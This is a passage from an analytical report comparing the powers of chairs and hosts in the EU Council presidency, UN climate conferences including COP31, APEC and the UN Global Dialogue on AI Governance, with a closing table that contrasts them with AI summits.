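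The president has almost no say over who attends. All members have a seat, the Council must invite the Commission unless ministers decide to meet without it, and the permanent secretariat issues the passes. Formal meetings take place in Brussels, or in Luxembourg in April, June and October, and moving one elsewhere requires unanimity. So the country holding the presidency usually hosts only informal meetings, which it can hold at home.

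The president also cannot adopt a law alone. Ministers vote on laws, and a majority of them can make the president open a vote it would rather delay. If one government blocks a set of political conclusions, the president sometimes publishes them as its own, much as the chair of a summit issues a chair's statement.

### Hungary's presidency in 2024

Hungary took over the presidency of the Council of the EU in July 2024, after Spain and Belgium, the other two countries in its group. It could not rename the Council, but it could choose a slogan for its six-month term without anyone's approval. It chose "Make Europe Great Again", an echo of Donald Trump's slogan.

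Within days Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had visited Kyiv, Moscow and Beijing on what he called a peace mission. Other EU leaders objected that the rotating presidency had no mandate to deal with Russia on the EU's behalf. The treaty does give that job to others, and Orbán said he was not representing the EU. But no rule stops a prime minister from travelling, and the presidency made his trip look more important than it would have a month earlier.

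The others responded where the rules left them free to act. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, decided to send senior officials instead of commissioners to informal meetings in Hungary. Several governments, mostly Nordic and Baltic, also kept their ministers at home. Josep Borrell, then the High Representative, moved an informal meeting of foreign ministers from Budapest to Brussels, which he could do because he chaired it rather than Hungary.

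Some members of the European Parliament wanted stronger measures against Hungary, but it kept the presidency for its full term. Formal meetings continued in Brussels, and in December ministers agreed to end checks at the land borders of Bulgaria and Romania, a Hungarian priority. Governments that joined the boycott lost little because they missed only meetings that had no power to adopt laws, whereas a government that boycotts an AI summit misses the entire event.

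EU enlargement shows how hard it is to tell what difference holding the presidency makes. Member states opened accession talks with Ukraine in the last week of Belgium's presidency. Under Hungary's, they took the next step with Albania but not with Ukraine. Hungary appeared to favour Albania as president, but it could have held up Ukraine without the presidency because each such step needs every member's agreement.

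### How much influence the rules leave

A single case like this can't separate the power of the presidency from that of the country holding it. Three quantitative studies tried to, and all found that the presidency has influence despite the rules.

Warntjen (2007), in *Steering the Union*, compared the Council's legislative activity on the environment with the priority each presidency gave the subject. He found more activity when the government holding the presidency cared about the environment. This is evidence that presidencies affect how much attention a subject gets, but it doesn't show that they affect results. A keen presidency may also bring forward work that ministers would have done later, in which case the total over several presidencies might not change.

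The other two studies looked at what the Council decided. Both used a dataset from around 2000, when the EU had 15 members. Researchers had interviewed well-placed experts about what each government wanted on more than 160 disputed points in nearly 70 proposed laws, and put the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. They placed the final decisions on the same scale, so the distance between each decision and what each government wanted could be measured.

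Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues (2007), in *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making*, found that a government had extra power over the result if it held the presidency in the final stage, when ministers adopted the law. Thomson (2008), in *The Council Presidency in the European Union*, also found that governments holding the presidency at adoption pulled decisions towards their own positions. His subtitle, "Responsibility with Power", reverses the old description of the presidency as "responsibility without power".

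A real advantage of this kind can still move a decision only a little. Suppose the outcome is an average of the governments' positions on a 100-point scale, where 14 governments want 40 and the president wants 90. With equal weights, the result is about 43. If the president counts double, the law moves only about three points, to 46, because the other 14 governments still want 40. The president gains more when the others are evenly split or do not care much.

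The two studies share most of their data, so they are less independent than they look. A president could also produce the same pattern by hurrying the laws that are going its way to a final vote and leaving the rest to its successor. Decisions adopted under its chairmanship would then be closer to its position even if it had not changed their content. That would still be power, but over timing rather than content. The rotation itself is less of a problem for the studies, because governments fix the order years ahead and can't arrange to hold the presidency when a favourite law comes up.

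The evidence comes from a smaller EU, before the 2009 rules. But it is better than any evidence on AI summits, where there have been only four cases and every host wrote the first draft of its declaration.

### Who sets the agenda at a UN climate conference

Every country that has joined the UN climate convention is a member of its annual conference, or COP, so the host does not choose which governments to invite. The host signs an agreement with the UN, typically promising to let delegates in, issue their visas promptly, protect their legal immunities, provide the buildings and security, and pay the extra cost of not meeting at the secretariat's seat in Bonn. Even with such an agreement, hotel prices rose so high before the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, that some delegations wanted to move the conference.

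Under the convention's draft rules of procedure, the secretariat prepares the provisional agenda in agreement with the president. Any party can propose an item, and the conference adopts the agenda at the start. Governments have applied these rules since the 1990s but never formally adopted them, because they could not agree on the voting rule. They therefore decide nearly everything by consensus, which can include the agenda. At preparatory talks in Bonn in June 2023, delegates did not agree on an agenda until the day before the two-week session ended.

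A president also can't drop unfinished business. Under Rule 16, an item that delegates have not finished goes onto the next agenda automatically unless the conference decides otherwise. The AI summits have no such rule. With one, France would have needed the other governments' agreement to drop the work on risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

The drawback is that the agenda keeps growing. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the 2026 negotiations, counted 160 items and 60 substantive mandates, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *COP31 Müzakereler Başkanı Bowen* (2026). No AI summit host has had to handle nearly as many.

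### One country hosts and another negotiates

The president of a climate conference, who runs the negotiations, usually comes from the host country but does not have to. Fiji presided over the 2017 conference in Bonn, Germany, and Chile presided over the 2019 conference in Madrid, Spain, after unrest at home made it give up the venue.

The arrangement for COP31, in the Turkish city of Antalya in November 2026, was more unusual. AFP's *Australia and Turkey reach hosting deal over climate summit* (2025) reported that both countries had wanted to host and neither would back down. They settled the dispute by dividing the job. The UNFCCC's *Türkiye-Australia Partnership Modalities* (2025) sets out the terms.

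Türkiye got the venue, the leaders' summit, the title of COP31 President and the "action agenda", which covers voluntary initiatives outside the negotiations. Australia's minister, Chris Bowen, would have "exclusive authority in relation to the negotiations". He would choose the people who steered each topic, hold consultations through the year and produce the draft texts. A preparatory meeting would take place in a Pacific island country. Bowen told Carbon Pulse's *COP30* that he expected to have "all the powers" to manage the talks, including issuing the cover decision, the overall political text.

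The deal gave neither government the last word, which is hard to reconcile with exclusive authority. If they disagreed, they would consult each other "until the difference is resolved to mutual satisfaction". Bowen also held his role by delegation from the Turkish president of the conference, Murat Kurum, and under the draft rules only Kurum's office could declare a decision adopted.

COP31 ended on 22 November, two days late and without agreement on its cover decision, the "Antalya pact", in what Al-Monitor's *Climate talks collapse in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) called a chaotic finale. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text in the final hours because it had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The first draft, on 16 November, called for faster action to phase out fossil fuels, but the second, three days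 later, did not mention them, according to *History* by Power Shift Africa, a campaigning think tank in Nairobi.

The most detailed account of the last night is *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). It relies on unnamed sources and was written for Third World Network, which generally supports developing countries' positions. According to this account, developing countries first went to the Australians to insist that the text contain only what everyone accepted. A wider group of them then took much the same message to the Turks. One frustrated negotiator suggested that Türkiye take over the negotiations, and several groups complained that nobody had consulted them for two days.

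The split gave delegates two governments to approach and may have caused delays, but it is much less clear that it caused the failure. Power Shift Africa reports that veteran observers blamed the joint leadership for leaving rival drafts unresolved, but adds that the two governments "somewhat managed" the problem and failed because of the substance of the talks. *COP31*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, attributes the failure to world politics and the need for consensus.

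The second explanation fits the facts better. One group would reject any text that didn't mention fossil fuels, and another would reject any text that included the plan for moving away from them, so there was no compromise for a chair to find. Conferences with a single president had also failed to reach an overall agreement, in The Hague in 2000 and in Copenhagen in 2009.

Countries still agreed on 36 agenda items, according to the presidency's count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Under Rule 16, three unfinished items carried over to the next conference, including one on how the climate talks make decisions.

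Türkiye had more success with electrification, a key theme of its presidency, where it did not need consensus. About 80 countries signed a target of getting 35 per cent of the world's final energy use from electricity by 2035, in the same way that countries sign an AI summit declaration. During the last night, a negotiator had told the presidency that it could issue its own declaration as long as the formal decision included only what everyone accepted.

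### Hong Kong and Taiwan in APEC

APEC calls its 21 members economies rather than countries, which lets China, Hong Kong and Taiwan all belong. The joint statement that ministers issued in Seoul lists all three among the participants (APEC, 1991).

South Korea, which held the chair, had brokered the terms. *Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC)* (1991), a file from the British government, which then ruled Hong Kong, describes Korean officials shuttling between three delegations in separate rooms of one hotel. Taiwan would take part as "Chinese Taipei", and any official except its foreign minister or vice-foreign minister could lead its delegation. Since APEC began holding leaders' summits in 1993, Taiwan has sent an envoy in place of its president.

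The rules for hosts are looser. APEC described its 2014 hosting guidelines as "not meant to be overly prescriptive". *一封電郵寄達的APEC邀請函* (魯, 2026), a commentary by a Taiwanese policy researcher, reports that a later version, from August 2023, is firmer about members: in principle, the host should formally invite all of them at least eight weeks before a meeting. Separate guidelines (APEC, 2020) cover outsiders who want to join APEC activities, from official meetings to training courses.

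The United States tested these understandings when it hosted in San Francisco in November 2023. In 2020 it had imposed sanctions on John Lee, who later became Hong Kong's leader. American officials said that participation would have to comply with American law, while China and Hong Kong insisted that a host must invite every member's leader. Lee did not go, and his government cited scheduling and sent the financial secretary, Paul Chan. Hong Kong was still represented, but American law had made it very difficult for its leader to attend. Because of the scheduling excuse, no one had to rule on whether a host's domestic law could obstruct a leader's attendance in this way.

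China had a stronger motive to exclude a participant when it hosted APEC in Shenzhen in November 2026. It considers Taiwan part of its territory and refuses to talk to President Lai Ching-te. AsiaOne's *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026) reported that Taiwan wanted a written guarantee of equal treatment. The two sides held 17 rounds of talks over two years, according to Webindia123's *Taiwan flags improper treatment by China during APEC meetings* (2026).

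A Chinese spokesperson said Taiwan could attend if it followed the one-China principle, the APEC memorandum and established practice, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026). The one-China principle is China's addition to APEC's terms, and Taiwan's government objected to any member setting political conditions for another.

China's treatment of Taiwan's ministers varied from meeting to meeting. In September, China kept Taiwan's economics minister out of a ministerial meeting on small businesses in Guangzhou, citing political reasons. The same month, Taiwan's labour minister attended a ministerial meeting in Nanjing and reported no slight.

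Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, confirmed on 2 November that China had emailed Taiwan's invitation to the APEC summit and that his ministry had protested, according to *中國以電郵邀台出席APEC峰會 外交部表達嚴正抗議* (謝, 2026). In 2014 a Chinese official delivered the invitation by hand. In 2001 China faxed it, and Taiwan stayed away that year after the two sides disagreed over Taiwan's choice of envoy.

As 魯 points out, the guidelines don't require anyone to deliver an invitation in person, and the email used Taiwan's correct APEC name. The invitation would be discriminatory only if other members got something better, and Taiwan's premier could not say whether they had. The eight-week deadline is easier to check. It fell on 23 September, so a first formal invitation after that date would have been late.

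Taiwan did attend the summit. Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer, represented Lai, and the 21 economies adopted a joint declaration, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026). Taiwanese scholars thought his visit went smoothly, though one said it was hard to arrange even a handshake with other leaders. Over the year, more than 400 Taiwanese officials and other representatives went to APEC meetings in China.

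China therefore admitted Taiwan, whose government it does not recognise, in the same year that the United States shut out South Africa, whose government it does. The 1991 terms probably help explain China's decision, partly because they are in writing and partly because they limit Taiwan as well as protecting it. They fix Taiwan's name and keep its foreign minister away, and China would have put those limits at risk by abandoning the deal. South Africa had no comparable agreement with the United States. China's wish for a successful summit with President Trump present also helped Taiwan, as did the support Taiwan had lined up from friendly governments.

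On other matters, an APEC host has about as much freedom as a G20 president. It picks the year's theme and can use the leaders' meeting to promote its own ideas. *Xi chairs APEC meeting, calls for building Asia-Pacific community* (Xiong, 2026) describes President Xi using the meeting to promote an "Asia-Pacific community". A joint declaration needs consensus. Papua New Guinea failed to reach consensus in 2018 and issued a chair's statement instead. In 2023 the United States published a joint declaration and a separate chair's statement that covered the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

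### The UN dialogue, settled before it had a chair

Governments made most of the decisions about the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance before anyone was in a position to host or preside over it. They made them in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which they adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, more than ten months before the first session.

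The resolution sets the name and lists seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, help for countries that lack computing power and skills, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. It excludes military AI from the discussions. Sessions last up to two days and alternate between Geneva and New York, alongside UN meetings already scheduled there. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

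The co-chairs "identify the main topics" and write a summary. They have discretion in both, since seven subjects won't fit equally into two days and nobody else has to approve the summary. But aiming for a negotiated declaration in July 2026 would have gone beyond their instructions, even if they had thought one was possible.

Governments bargained hard over the form of the result. Under a June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025), they would have held consultations on a full General Assembly resolution on AI governance. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted that this plan had been dropped by 17 July. In the final version, the co-chairs of the second session must consult governments and "agree on common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a later UN review. An understanding is weaker than a resolution but stronger than a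 summary, because governments have to accept it.

At an AI summit, a government that fears a strong text waits for the host's draft and threatens not to sign. Because the UN fixed the form of the outcome early, such a government had to object a year ahead, in a negotiation over procedure that few people outside New York followed. A small delegation that missed that negotiation had little chance to reopen the question later. The General Assembly can revise the terms when it reviews the UN's wider digital agreement.

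Switzerland's position shows the difference between the two systems. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025) records that the General Assembly's president opened the process in New York in September 2025. Switzerland hosted the first full session in Geneva in July 2026, but it could not choose the session's name, subjects, chairs or form of result. It will have a say in all of these when it hosts a meeting on much the same subject in the same city less than a year later.

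The UN rules are also stricter about money. Companies and foundations may help pay for the dialogue, but their contributions must be public. The Swiss ban on sponsors' influence over the Geneva summit is a stronger promise but harder for outsiders to check.

### The four powers across the forums

| Forum | Name | Themes | Guests | Outcome documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Council | Fixed, though a presidency picks its slogan | Shared 18-month programme; members can add items; ministers adopt the agenda | Members attend by right | Ministers vote; a president can publish conclusions of its own |
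| UN climate conferences | Fixed | Secretariat drafts the agenda with the president; parties add items and adopt it | The host must admit every party | Consensus, with voluntary pledges on the side |
| APEC | Fixed | The host picks the year's theme | The host should invite all 21 members, but has obstructed some representatives | Consensus, or a chair's statement |
| UN dialogue on AI | Fixed by the General Assembly | Seven subjects in the resolution; co-chairs pick the main topics | Open to all UN members and other interested groups | Co-chairs' summary, then "common understandings" from the second session |
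| G7 and G20 | Fixed by custom | The presidency chooses | Members attend by custom, which the United States broke in 2026; the presidency picks the guests | Consensus by custom, or a chair's statement |
| AI summits | The host chooses | The host chooses | The host chooses | The host drafts, and each government decides whether to sign |
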